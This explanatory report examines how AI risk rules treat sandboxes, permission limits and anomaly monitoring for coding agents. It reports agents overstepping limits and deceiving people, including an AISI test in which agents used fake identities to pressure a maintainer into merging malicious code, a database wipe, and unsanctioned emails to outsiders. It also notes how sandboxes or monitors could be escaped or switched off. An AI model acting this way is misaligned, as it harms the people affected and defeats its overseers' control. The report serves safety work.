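# Safeguards against unanticipated AI failures under rules that tie controls to named risks

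## What is a control tied to a named risk, and what is a general-purpose defense?

Many AI safety rules ask a developer to list the ways a system could cause harm and show which safeguard addresses each one. The EU's AI Act contains a version of this requirement, and engineers in older industries have long worked in a similar way. General-purpose defenses fit this format badly because they aren't specific to one listed harm. A sandbox, an isolated computing environment that restricts what a program can reach, limits damage from any cause, as do limits on what a system may do. Monitoring for unusual activity can expose trouble before anyone knows its source. These defenses may be the only protection when something happens that nobody listed. It is therefore important to ask whether such rules put them at a disadvantage, how much protection is lost if so, and whether a rule could give them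 proper credit while still letting an inspector check compliance.

In a hypothetical example, a company sells an AI agent, meaning a language model connected to tools so that it can act over many steps. The agent writes code for customers and runs it.

### The trace table

The basic vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide that two international standards bodies wrote for people who draft safety standards. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the agent's ability to delete files. A risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity, such as a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of losing a customer's order history. A control, or safeguard, is any measure meant to reduce risk, and residual risk is the risk that remains once the controls are in place.

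ISO/IEC describe risk reduction as a loop. For each hazard, the assessor identifies it, estimates the risk, judges whether the risk is tolerable, and if not, reduces it until it is. The company runs the loop four times and produces a table.

| Hazard | Control | How the control works |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes customer data | Confirmation step | A person must approve each deletion |
| The agent leaks credentials | Secret scanner | Software searches outgoing text and code for strings that look like passwords or keys |
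| The agent inserts vulnerable code | Code review | A person reads the code before the customer gets it |
| The agent runs up computing bills | Spending cap | The agent halts when its costs reach a set amount |

Once the company adds a probability and a severity to each row, it has four named risks. A named risk is one that somebody has written down in a law, a code or the developer's own assessment. Each control in the table is a targeted control, designed to reduce one of these risks. A traceability rule requires the company to show which named risk each control addresses. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, add that a risk register should document the assumptions behind the list, the methods used to find risks, and every change over time. After an accident, an outsider can use this history to establish whether the company had listed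 the danger beforehand.

The failure in the first row has happened before. Mallett (2026) reported in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* that in April 2026 the coding agent Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds. Nobody can step in that fast, so a pause before deletion is a sensible control for that particular risk.

The company calculates the residual risk from four rows, so a danger without a row adds nothing to the figure, however grave it is. ISO/IEC acknowledge this limit. They define "safe" as protected from "recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm", and reject the popular idea that it means protected from all hazards.

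### Three defenses with no row of their own

The company also runs its agent in a sandbox, gives it narrow permissions and watches its activity for anomalies. These are general-purpose defenses, which limit or reveal harm whatever its cause.

A sandbox limits what a program can reach. To open a file or a network connection, a program must send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the sandbox makes sure that requests outside a fixed allowance fail. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) lists what that allowance usually contains: a restricted view of the files, bounded network access, and no credentials beyond those that someone has explicitly granted. The refusal is the same whether the request comes from a confused model, a hijacked model or an ordinary bug. This matters for coding agents because they routinely run commands and downloaded scripts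 that no human has reviewed, as *Sandlock* (2026) points out. The company's reviewers read the code that the agent delivers but never see most of what it runs along the way.

Sandboxes vary in strength. Standard containers share the host machine's kernel, so one flaw in that kernel is enough for an escape. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) therefore calls for stronger isolation where agents execute generated code. OpenAI's Codex runs its tasks in a sandbox by default, according to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), but *SideKernel* (2026) reports, on anecdotal evidence, that most users of coding agents run them without a sandbox.

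Narrow permissions are one form of capability limit, a restriction on what a model can do or on the tools, permissions, time or money available to it. They address what security engineers call ambient authority, which *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) explains as credentials and permissions that are automatically available in the environment where a program runs. For example, a programmer's laptop may hold a key to the live customer database, and an agent started on that laptop can use the key even though nobody decided that it should. With narrow permissions, someone has to decide to give the agent that access. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* describes how Anthropic's Claude Code, for instance, starts with permission to read and needs the user's approval before it writes.

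*Containing the Autonomous Operator* has stricter rules, which apply to agents that manage servers. Such an agent may not delete a running workload and must submit a proposed change instead. It also may not scale a workload down to zero, because that would get around the first ban. Someone had to anticipate that workaround, so a list of forbidden actions has the same weakness as a list of hazards. A list that permits certain actions and forbids all others depends less on foresight.

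In anomaly detection, the company records the agent's ordinary activity, such as the addresses it connects to, the volume of data it sends, and the number of files it changes in an hour. When activity strays far from that record, software raises an alarm and a person investigates. This can detect failures that nobody described in advance. But the alarm doesn't stop the activity by itself, and harmful acts that resemble ordinary work don't trigger it.

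Where do these defenses belong in the trace table? The company can try them against each row.

| Hazard | Sandbox | Narrow permissions | Anomaly detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes customer data | Protects data outside the sandbox, but not the data that the task requires inside it | Prevent deletion, unless the task requires the right to delete | Shows a burst of deletions, perhaps too late |
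| Leaks credentials | Keeps most credentials out of reach and blocks unapproved destinations | Leave fewer credentials to leak | Flags odd outgoing traffic |
| Inserts vulnerable code | Contains the code during tests, but not after delivery | Stop the agent from releasing code on its own | Helps little, since flawed code looks like other code |
| Runs up computing bills | Can limit processor time and memory, but not charges from outside services | Stop the agent from renting more machines | Flags a jump in spending |

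Every cell has an entry, but none matches its row as closely as the secret scanner matches "leaks credentials". The company could accurately write "sandbox" beside all four hazards, but an inspector would learn very little from that, because the size of the benefit depends on details such as which keys the company chose to place inside. Writing it beside only one hazard would understate what the sandbox does.

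Safety engineers usually want both kinds of control at once. Defense in depth means using several layers of protection so that one failure does not lead to harm. *Defense in depth*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), defines the layers as independent and says the designer relies exclusively on none of them, however robust. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), sets out five levels, from careful design and construction to emergency response outside the plant. The second level combines control and limiting systems with surveillance, which is roughly what capability limits and anomaly detection provide for software. Layers can easily lose their independence, for example if the company's monitoring program runs inside the same sandbox as the agent. An agent that gains control of the sandbox could then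 switch off the monitor too.

### A failure missing from the table

Suppose the agent does something nobody at the company had thought of. It gets stuck on a task, so it emails a stranger who maintains a software library, describes the customer's unreleased product and asks for a fix.

The confirmation step would not be triggered, because the agent deletes nothing. The secret scanner would catch the message only if it contained a key. Reviewers would see the finished code but not the agent's emails, and an email costs too little to reach the spending cap. A sandbox that allows connections only to approved addresses would block the message, and so would permissions that don't include sending email. If the company had left the network open, anomaly detection might still have flagged the agent's first connection to a mail server. In each case, the outcome depends on how tightly the company had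 configured the defense before it had this danger in mind.

In the summer of 2026, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations during a cybersecurity test, according to *Incident Report*, a disclosure by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In the most serious case, an agent created fake online identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into approving malicious code (Alspach, 2026, *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*). The institute had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet, so its testing setup did not block that route. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that the institute began investigating after it noticed "unusual data transfers" leaving its systems.

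A milder episode shows how an act can fall outside a list of prohibitions. *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026) reprints a message from a sender that described itself as an autonomous AI agent. By its account, its operator had given it full control of a server, a few dollars, a metered budget and 24 hours to make more money. Three rules barred it from borrowing the operator's identity, from forging documents or defeating identity checks, and from claiming to be human when someone sincerely asked. It set up its own mail server and wrote to Schneier, a well-known security specialist, to report a finding. None of the three rules forbade this, and its budget and permissions allowed it.

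### Three kinds of unanticipated failure

An unanticipated failure is one of a kind that the risk assessment in force at the time did not include. Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, separates three reasons a danger can be missing from an assessment, because they call for different measures. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Black Swans* (2017), to which Aven was a key contributor, explains the distinction with the example of a man, John, who drinks water from a container every day until one day it holds poison.

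Some failures are unknown to everyone. For John, that would be a poison no chemist had ever come across. Research could not have put it on anyone's list, so a targeted control could help only by luck, leaving only general-purpose defenses to rely on. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association considers such events less likely where knowledge is strong and experience extensive, as in the petroleum industry. This gives little reassurance about AI agents, a field that Ziosi and colleagues describe as having limited historical experience and rapidly changing uses.

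Other failures are known elsewhere but not to the assessor. Specialists know about the poison, but whoever checked John's container did not ask them. The coding company made the same mistake. Language models sometimes invent the names of software packages, and an attacker can publish malware under an invented name, which the agent then installs. *SideKernel* includes this among the established dangers of coding agents, but the company's table has no row for it. A better search would have found it, so the company could fix this by lengthening its list, but searches have limits. Ziosi and colleagues warn that AI incident databases rest largely on voluntary reports and may favor the most publicized events, and they cite earlier work on how a catalog of risks can give a misleading sense of completeness.

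The remaining failures are those that the assessor considered and dismissed. John's analyst lists poisonous liquids and rules one out on physical grounds, but that is the liquid in the container. At the company, someone may have suggested that the agent could contact outsiders, and colleagues may have dismissed the idea because it never happened in testing. The danger is then recorded in the minutes of a meeting, but no control addresses it, so it counts as absent from the assessment. *Out of sight but still in mind* warns that when knowledge is scant, a very low probability is not a good enough reason to disregard an event with grave consequences. A few weeks of testing gives the company little knowledge of an agent that will work for thousands of customers.

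These categories overlap. Until about 1960, according to the Norwegian Oil and Gas Association, it was accepted that natural gas could not explode in the open air. Experiments supported the belief, but they had used too little gas, so the danger was both unknown to everyone and dismissed. A danger can also move between categories over time. An assessor who overlooked deceptive approaches to outsiders in June 2026 had a better excuse than one who overlooked them after the AI Security Institute's disclosure that August. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again—this time with a heap of deception* reported that even the institute, whose job is to test for dangerous behavior, had not anticipated how severe it would be.

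### How much a name covers

Whether a danger was on the list depends heavily on how it was worded. For example, the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon suffered a blowout in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. A blowout is an obvious entry in any risk analysis for a well, but according to the Norwegian Oil and Gas Association, nobody foresaw the combination of failures that occurred. The crew misjudged pressure tests and missed fluid entering the well, the diverter could not divert the gas, and the cutting valve failed to seal. An assessor who had listed "blowout" would have named the danger, but one who had listed particular sequences of faults probably would not have.

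The same thing happens with software. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* concerns a fault with folder entries that redirect elsewhere on the disk. The row "deletes customer data" covers such a case if the files belong to customers, but a row about delete commands sent to the customer database would not. Even when the row fits, the targeted control may fail, because someone who approves deleting one folder may not realize that it leads to another.

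Electropedia's *hazard* (2013), an entry in an online technical vocabulary, allows a hazard's name to indicate either its origin or the nature of the expected harm, as in "drowning hazard". "Leaks credentials" names a narrow harm and excludes most surprises. "Acts outside its assigned workspace" names an origin, and it covers the email to strangers, the use of a stray key to the live database, and many failures that nobody has imagined yet. If the company adds that row, the sandbox becomes a targeted control without any change to the software.

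The spending cap shows the same effect in reverse. It is a capability limit and would halt an agent that spent a week on a project nobody foresaw, but it looks like a targeted control because the company happened to write a row about bills.

The company could word its hazards broadly, but only up to a point. It can roughly estimate the probability and financial cost of a leaked key. Acting outside the workspace could have consequences ranging from one wasted connection to a ruined customer, so the severity, and therefore the risk, is very hard to estimate. The broad row also misses surprises inside the workspace, such as a new type of flaw in the code itself. An even broader row, "does something harmful", would cover every failure but leave an inspector with nothing to check. Rows that name an unsafe state of the system, such as "outside its assigned workspace", are broader than a leaked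 key but narrower than "does something harmful", and a rule could ask developers to trace controls to such states.

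## Why do regulators want each control tied to a named risk?

An inspector who visits the coding company can't watch the agent for a year, so she works mainly from documents, as inspectors in older industries do. Under ISO 14971, the international standard on managing the risks of medical devices, an inspector checks most requirements by reading the manufacturer's risk management file. The case for traceability starts from this limitation. If the inspector has little more than a file, its entries should be specific enough for her to catch mistakes.

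### What an inspector can do with a trace table

In the trace table, the company claims that a secret scanner keeps credentials from leaking. The inspector can test this by putting a fake password in a test project, asking the agent to publish the code and seeing whether the scanner blocks the password. If the scanner misses a password that the agent has split across two files, the company has a specific fault to fix. If the company's file said only that the agent runs in a secure environment with strong safeguards, the inspector could hardly dispute it, because no particular event would prove it false.

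The table also makes gaps easy to see. If the cell beside a hazard is empty, the company must either add a control or explain why the risk is tolerable without one. The table remains useful after the first inspection. If a new manager wants to drop the confirmation step two years later because customers find it slow, the row shows him which risk the step is there to control.

Reading the table in the other direction, from control to hazard, exposes controls with no clear purpose. For example, a script might restart the company's servers every night because of a bug that was fixed long ago. Nobody can name a hazard that the script addresses, and it may interrupt the agent halfway through moving a customer's data. Every control adds parts that can break, so an engineer who finds one with no clear purpose will want to either identify its purpose or remove it. A sandbox can look like such a leftover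 in the table because its purpose is broader than any one row.

A named risk also lets the company compare cost with benefit. If losing a customer's order history costs $200,000 and has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year, the expected loss is $200 a year. A confirmation step that prevents nine in ten such losses saves $180 a year per customer, so it is worth having if the approvals take less than $180 of staff time. The company can't make this calculation for a danger nobody has listed, because it has no probability or cost to work with. Chemical engineers go further and formally require certain protective layers to be specific to one hazard before counting them.

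### Medical devices: from hazard to residual risk

Standards Malaysia's *Medical devices* (2009) reproduces the 2007 edition of ISO 14971 word for word, and the current 2019 edition keeps the same basic method. The risk management file must link each hazard the manufacturer has identified to the analysis of its risk, the decision on whether that risk needs reducing, the controls and the evidence that they work, and the judgment on whether the residual risk is acceptable.

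Take an invented example, a pump that delivers a painkiller into a patient's vein. Too much of the drug can stop a patient's breathing, so an overdose is a hazard. The standard distinguishes this from a hazardous situation, the circumstance that exposes someone to the hazard. Here, the drug might flow freely while a nurse changes the syringe. As van Vroonhoven (2022), in *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971*, explains, the manufacturer can split the probability of harm, P, into two parts:

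P = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs, and P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm. If the drug flows freely in one of every 1,000 syringe changes, and one in 20 of those patients is harmed, then P, the product of P1 and P2, is one in 20,000.

The manufacturer decides this is too high. ISO 14971 ranks controls in order of preference, with a safer design first, then a protective measure, then a warning to users. The manufacturer finds no design that rules out free flow, so it adds a valve that closes when the syringe comes out. It must then verify both that the valve is in the pumps and that it works. If tests show that free flow now occurs in one in 100,000 changes, and P2 stays the same, the residual probability is one in two million.

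Next, the manufacturer must check whether the valve creates a new hazard or makes an existing risk worse. A valve that sticks shut would leave a patient in pain, so the manufacturer must analyze that danger separately. General-purpose defenses should get the same check, because an anomaly detector that froze the coding agent partway through a database change could leave a customer with a mix of old and new data.

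After dealing with each risk separately, the manufacturer considers them together. Van Vroonhoven, who convened the international working group on the standard, gives two reasons. Several small risks can add up to a large one, and a single control may be used to control two independent risks. The second reason applies strongly to sandboxes. If the coding company wrote "sandbox" in all four rows, one flaw in the sandbox could weaken the protection in all of them. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event or weakness defeats several layers at once. A trace table shows this dependence, which is a good reason to include general-purpose defenses in it.

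ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to trace each hazard to its controls, but it doesn't require every safeguard to address a hazard. A manufacturer may add a safeguard that addresses none of the listed hazards, but the file will then record no risk reduction for it. Even a safeguard that does help with listed hazards can go unmeasured. Where a control is always part of the design, van Vroonhoven discourages manufacturers from estimating the theoretical risk without it. That spares them a pointless exercise, but a company whose agent has run in a sandbox since the first prototype may then have no estimate of how much the sandbox reduces risk.

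The standard leaves some room for poorly understood dangers. When a manufacturer can't estimate the probability of harm, it must still list the possible consequences and use them in deciding what to do. According to the foreword in AAMI's *Medical devices—Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), the American adoption of the current edition, the test for the overall residual risk may differ from the test for individual risks. A manufacturer could discuss a broad safeguard when evaluating the overall risk, but that evaluation is still based on the risks already in the file.

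Once the device is on sale, the manufacturer must actively look for hazards it missed, including by studying public information about similar products. In the coding company's case, another developer's accident could therefore reveal the missing row before the company had an accident itself. But someone still has to have the first accident or notice the danger beforehand.

### Aircraft software: from code to requirement

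Aviation engineers trace controls to risks differently. Two industry bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, finished their main software guidance, DO-178C, in 2011. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) describes how DO-178C sorts software into levels by the worst effect that misbehavior could have on the aircraft. Level A has the strictest objectives and level E has none.

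Developers begin with requirements for the whole system, derive more detailed requirements for the software, and write code to meet them. They must be able to trace the links between requirements, code, and tests in both directions. *What Is DO-178C?*, by Jama Software, which sells tools for this work, explains that tracing forward confirms that developers have implemented and tested every requirement, while tracing backward confirms that every line of code and every test is justified by a requirement.

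The backward trace exposes code that serves no requirement, which is dangerous in an aircraft. During an emergency, a pilot could encounter a function that nobody specified. Testers also write their tests from the requirements, so such code may never have run before the aircraft flies.

At the more critical levels, the team looks for such code by running its tests and recording which parts of the program run. If a part never runs, the team has to find out why. If the tests were too thin, or the requirements left out something useful that the code does, the team adds the missing test or requirement. The team must remove extraneous code, such as the remains of a canceled feature, and work out how much to retest. It may keep code that is present on purpose but switched off, perhaps because it serves another model of aircraft, if it shows that the code can't run by accident. DO-178C also warns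 against mistaking defensive programming, which makes software more robust, for dead code.

Developers can add a protective feature that the system requirements don't mention by writing a derived requirement, which need not trace directly to any higher-level requirement. Suppose a programmer wants a watchdog timer, which restarts a program when it stops responding, but can't say which fault would make the program freeze. The team writes a derived requirement for the timer, states why it exists, and passes it to the people who assess the safety of the whole system. They consider, for instance, whether a restart during landing would be worse than a frozen program. The timer's code then traces to the derived requirement, and testers can check that the restart happens within the specified time.

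This is an important precedent for general-purpose defenses because the watchdog has a stated function, a reason and a test, even though nobody has named the fault it will catch. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), which guides its engineers through the revised document, groups derived requirements under coordination between system and software work. It also lists partitioning among DO-178C's architectural considerations. Partitioning isolates software components so that a fault in one doesn't spread to others, much as a sandbox does.

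But tracing to requirements only helps if the requirements are good. Holloway and Graydon reconstructed the argument implicit in DO-178C and observe that it relies fundamentally on a separate safety process and the system requirements. A perfect trace can show that the software does what the engineers specified, but someone else must establish that the specification is safe.

A language model's behavior comes largely from numerical values set during training, and engineers can't match each value to a requirement as they can with a line of code. The coding company can trace its secret scanner, permissions and sandbox to requirements, but it can't use backward tracing to rule out an unwanted function inside the model. It therefore has more reason to want protection outside the model.

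### When a developer may stop looking

Legal scholars have also argued from legal certainty. In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) credit Schuett with explaining how the parts of Article 9, the Act's risk management provision, fit together. Schuett analysed the European Commission's 2021 proposal and suggested changes to it before lawmakers agreed on the final text. The proposal required providers of high-risk AI systems to identify "known and foreseeable" risks, but it didn't define either word.

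In Schuett's reading, a risk is known if the harm has already happened somewhere or is certain to happen, and if the provider could have learned of it with reasonable effort. A company therefore can't escape its duty by staying uninformed. A risk is foreseeable if it has not yet materialized but somebody can already identify it. Because a company can always search longer, providers need to know when they may stop, but a provider that causes serious harm should not be able to excuse itself by saying it didn't foresee the danger.

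Schuett's rule of thumb is that the greater the potential harm, the more effort a provider should make to foresee it. A provider should find it extremely hard to argue convincingly that nobody could have foreseen a catastrophic risk. The coding company might reasonably spend an afternoon thinking about billing errors. If its agent works on hospital systems, an afternoon would not be enough, and the company should probably hire outside specialists to try to provoke dangerous behavior.

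The rule is sensible, but the chance of finding a danger matters as well as its severity. Another month of searching may have little chance of finding anything, however bad the undiscovered danger would be. The company could then do more good by spending the money on tighter isolation, which works even against dangers nobody has found. A duty only to search for risks and treat the ones found gives the company no particular reason to do this.

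Providers need legal certainty about where their duties end, and a list of hazards is one way to give it. A rule requiring them to run the agent in a sandbox that blocks all but approved network addresses would also be definite, and an inspector could test it. The need for certainty is a reason against an open-ended duty to prevent all unforeseen harm, but not against a specific duty to install a general-purpose defense.

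A related uncertainty is when a provider may stop reducing the risks it has found. The 2021 proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development. Fraser and Bello y Villarino consider this unworkable, partly because of what happened with medical devices. In 2010, the Commission objected to a version of ISO 14971 that let manufacturers weigh costs when deciding whether a risk was acceptable. After the standard changed, the bodies that certify devices reported uncertainty about "where to stop reducing risk", and some consultants advised manufacturers to put their economic analysis in a separate document. Cost still influenced the decision under the strict wording, but inspectors were less likely to see how manufacturers weighed it.

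Fraser and Bello y Villarino prefer a standard of reasonableness taken largely from negligence law. What counts as reasonable depends on how likely and how severe the harm is, what the precaution costs, and how much it reduces the usefulness of the activity. A speed limit of five kilometers an hour would prevent many deaths, but few people would accept it. They therefore favored the European Parliament's amendments, one of which called for "appropriate and targeted" measures. The phrase remains in the final Act.

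Reasonableness in this sense need not count against broad defenses. The authors would give risk more weight than cost, and they want providers to err on the side of caution when uncertain. They suggest a test from British safety law, under which a company may generally skip a measure only if its burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Under that test, a company would find it hard to refuse an inexpensive sandbox that barely slows the agent, even if it had only a rough idea of what the sandbox would prevent. An expensive sandbox would be harder to justify, because the company would have to put some value on harms it couldn't describe.

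### What a full table leaves out

According to the rationale accompanying the 2007 edition of ISO 14971 (Standards Malaysia), traceability is needed to establish that the risk management process is complete. The same passage lists several ways it can be incomplete: a manufacturer may fail to identify a hazard, assess a risk, specify a control or put it into practice, or the control may not work.

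The claim holds for most of these failures. An inspector can find a missing assessment, control or test result because it leaves a blank in the table, but an unidentified hazard has no row. The formal check at the end doesn't help either, since it covers only the hazardous situations that the manufacturer has identified. The coding company's table has four hazards and a control for each, so its coverage is 100 percent. The table would look the same if the agent posed ten serious hazards and the true coverage were 40 percent.

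Defenders can fairly answer that a written list of risks is easier to correct than an unwritten one. An experienced reviewer who reads four rows may notice that invented package names are missing, which she could not do with a general promise of safety. But she can still add only dangers that somebody already knows about.

Completing the documents may also replace the thinking they are supposed to record. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. The Nimrod Review, which the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave published in 2009, concluded that the fire most likely started when escaped fuel touched a hot air duct.

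Between 2001 and 2005, BAE Systems, which made the aircraft, and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for it, a set of documents meant to show that it was acceptably safe. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and that the work became largely a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems left about 40 percent of the hazards open and 30 percent unclassified, and did not make clear to its customer at handover how much was unfinished. The fire danger from the duct had its own entry, but the ministry's team wrongly rated it as tolerable.

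Those who favor traceability reply that the tracing was done badly, and the details largely support them. Hundreds of pages of vague reassurance would have been no better, and an open entry is the kind of warning a hazard log should give. Haddon-Cave could identify who had misjudged the duct partly because the log recorded the judgment. He wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand, with more of the work done by people who knew the aircraft. He proposed calling them "risk cases" to discourage the assumption that the answer was already known.

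The Nimrod accident is weak evidence against listing hazards, since the fatal one was on the list. It is better evidence that a regulator can't rely on an entry just because it exists. A company that needs approval has a reason to fill every cell even if no one has thought hard about the contents, and an inspector who only counts filled cells won't notice. To find out, she would have to test some of the controls herself and question the people who rated the risks.

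## What do AI laws and codes require, and where do they call for general-purpose defenses?

An inspector can demand only what the rules require, and the rules differ in ways that affect whether a developer must use a sandbox. Some contain a closed list of risks, so a developer has no duty to look beyond it. Others leave the list open but require controls that address a risk on it. A few also require a general-purpose defense, regardless of which risks are listed.

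### Targeted measures under the AI Act

The AI Act's most detailed safety duties apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it has a use listed in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants, or because it belongs to a product already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device. A coding agent wouldn't normally qualify, so suppose the company adapts its agent to read job applications, write code that compares them and give employers a shortlist.

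Article 9 would then require the company to manage risks throughout the system's life. The European Commission's *Article 9*, which includes the amendments made up to July 2026, sets out four steps in paragraph 2:

- **(a)** The provider identifies and analyzes the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when customers use the system as intended. The company might list the risk that the agent ranks women below equally qualified men.
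- **(b)** The provider estimates and evaluates the risks that may emerge in intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse. An employer might reject everyone below the agent's cutoff without reading a single application.
- **(c)** The provider evaluates other risks that may arise, using data it collects after release. Suppose the logs show that the agent has been emailing applicants' current bosses to ask for references.
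- **(d)** The provider adopts "appropriate and targeted risk management measures designed to address the risks identified" under point (a).

Point (d) refers back only to point (a). Read literally, the four steps would require the company to evaluate the emails it discovered under point (c) but not to do anything about them. Two other parts of the article prevent this result. The steps form a continuous cycle, so in the next round the emails are a known risk and fall under point (a). Paragraph 5 also requires the provider to eliminate or reduce, as far as technically feasible, the risks it has identified and evaluated under any part of paragraph 2. But both provisions apply only after somebody has found the danger. Nothing in the four steps would have led the company to block outgoing mail before the first email.

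Article 9 doesn't define "targeted", so it's unclear how much the word excludes. It could mean only that a measure should suit the system. Point (d) also uses the plural for both measures and risks, so one measure may address several risks. The company could cite its sandbox as protection against a leak of applicants' data and tampering with the employer's records, which are both on its list of risks. It couldn't satisfy point (d) by arguing that the sandbox protects against dangers nobody has found, but it may still install the sandbox for that reason, because Article 9 doesn't prohibit extra safeguards.

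Paragraph 6 uses the word again, requiring providers to test their systems to find the most appropriate and targeted measures. They must test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. This suits a named risk, such as a gap between men's and women's scores. The company can't set a threshold for a behavior that nobody has thought of, but it can set one for the defense. For example, it could require the sandbox to block every one of 10,000 attempts to reach an unapproved address.

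Paragraph 3 limits Article 9 to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through the system's design or development, or by providing technical information. For instance, the article doesn't make the company responsible for high unemployment among the applicants. This limit probably isn't another obstacle to general-purpose defenses, because if a sandbox would contain an unforeseen failure, the provider can reduce that risk through design. Such failures fall outside the assessment because point (a) covers only known and reasonably foreseeable risks.

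Paragraph 5 requires the residual risk to be acceptable for each hazard and for the system overall. The overall judgment is the more promising place for a sandbox because it doesn't concern any single hazard. However, the paragraph applies to the measures adopted under point (d), so a strict assessor could insist that the company combine only the listed risks. The wording also allows a more generous assessor to ask what would happen if the company had missed something.

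### Oversight and resilience, whatever the list contains

Two nearby articles apply to the same systems and don't depend on the provider's list of risks. The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires the provider to build the system so that the people overseeing it can follow what it does, notice when it malfunctions or behaves unexpectedly, and respond. They must also be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. An overseer who notices the agent writing to applicants' bosses can stop it even though the provider never listed that danger.

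Oversight under Article 14 is meant in particular to reduce risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. It is therefore a backstop, like an extra layer in defense in depth. But the oversight must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use, so a company that has overlooked a serious danger may also conclude that light oversight is enough.

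Article 14 also relies on people. It requires that overseers be able to detect anomalies, but it doesn't mention automatic alarms. A company might comply with a screen that shows what its agents are doing, even if one employee has to watch hundreds of them. A stop button wouldn't have helped the company that lost its database in nine seconds. A sandbox would protect better against fast failures because it works without anyone watching, but Article 14 doesn't call for one.

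Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, comes closer to requiring general-purpose defenses. *Article 15*, as published online by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its surroundings. Providers must take technical and organizational measures to achieve this. Because this duty applies to errors in general, it also covers those nobody predicted.

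The article is less strict about how to achieve this resilience. Providers *may* use redundant technical solutions, which *may* include backup or fail-safe plans. For the applicant-ranking agent, a fail-safe plan could send all applications to a human whenever the agent can't reach the complete set, whether because of a network fault, a bug or an attack. A company without such a plan would not break Article 15 for that reason alone, because it could argue that it had made the system resilient in other ways.

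High-risk systems must also resist outsiders who exploit their vulnerabilities, such as an applicant who hides instructions to the agent in a résumé. For this requirement, Article 15 names particular attacks, including manipulated training data and inputs that cause a model to make a mistake. Where appropriate, the provider needs measures to prevent, detect and respond to these attacks. A sandbox would limit what a hijacked agent could do, so the company could present it as one of these measures.

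The provider can also use that sandbox in its Article 9 assessment. Article 9(4) requires the provider to consider how the measures interact when it applies all of these requirements together. The provider could describe the sandbox in full under Article 15 and refer to it beside each risk it reduces. This is probably the safest way to document a general-purpose defense under the Act, since Article 15's resilience duty gives the defense a legal purpose of its own.

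None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set new start dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. A system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. If the company launched its applicant-ranking agent in November 2027 and sold it only to private employers, it could keep the same design without ever preparing an Article 9 assessment.

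The Omnibus also shows how long it can take to add a danger to a closed list. Article 5 of the Act bans certain AI practices, but the original list did not specifically cover systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. Lawmakers added a ban, citing the spread of such systems since they had adopted the Act. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, more than two years after the Act entered into force. It applies even if a system's provider never intended such images, as long as they are a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards.

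### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The Act sets separate duties for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots and coding agents. Providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale risks specific to highly capable models. A voluntary code explains how. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta said it would not sign, according to CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University. CSET says the main attraction of signing is that regulators will presume that a company following the Code complies with the Act.

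These duties already apply, and the Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

The safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, describes a cycle much like the one for high-risk systems. Under Measure 1.2, the provider identifies systemic risks, analyzes each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. The provider must complete the full cycle before releasing a model, and it continues with lighter tests and monitoring throughout the model's life.

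The list of risks is open but has a fixed core. Appendix 1.4 names four risks that every provider must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

Measure 2.1 also requires the provider to look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The provider must consider incidents, near misses and information from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

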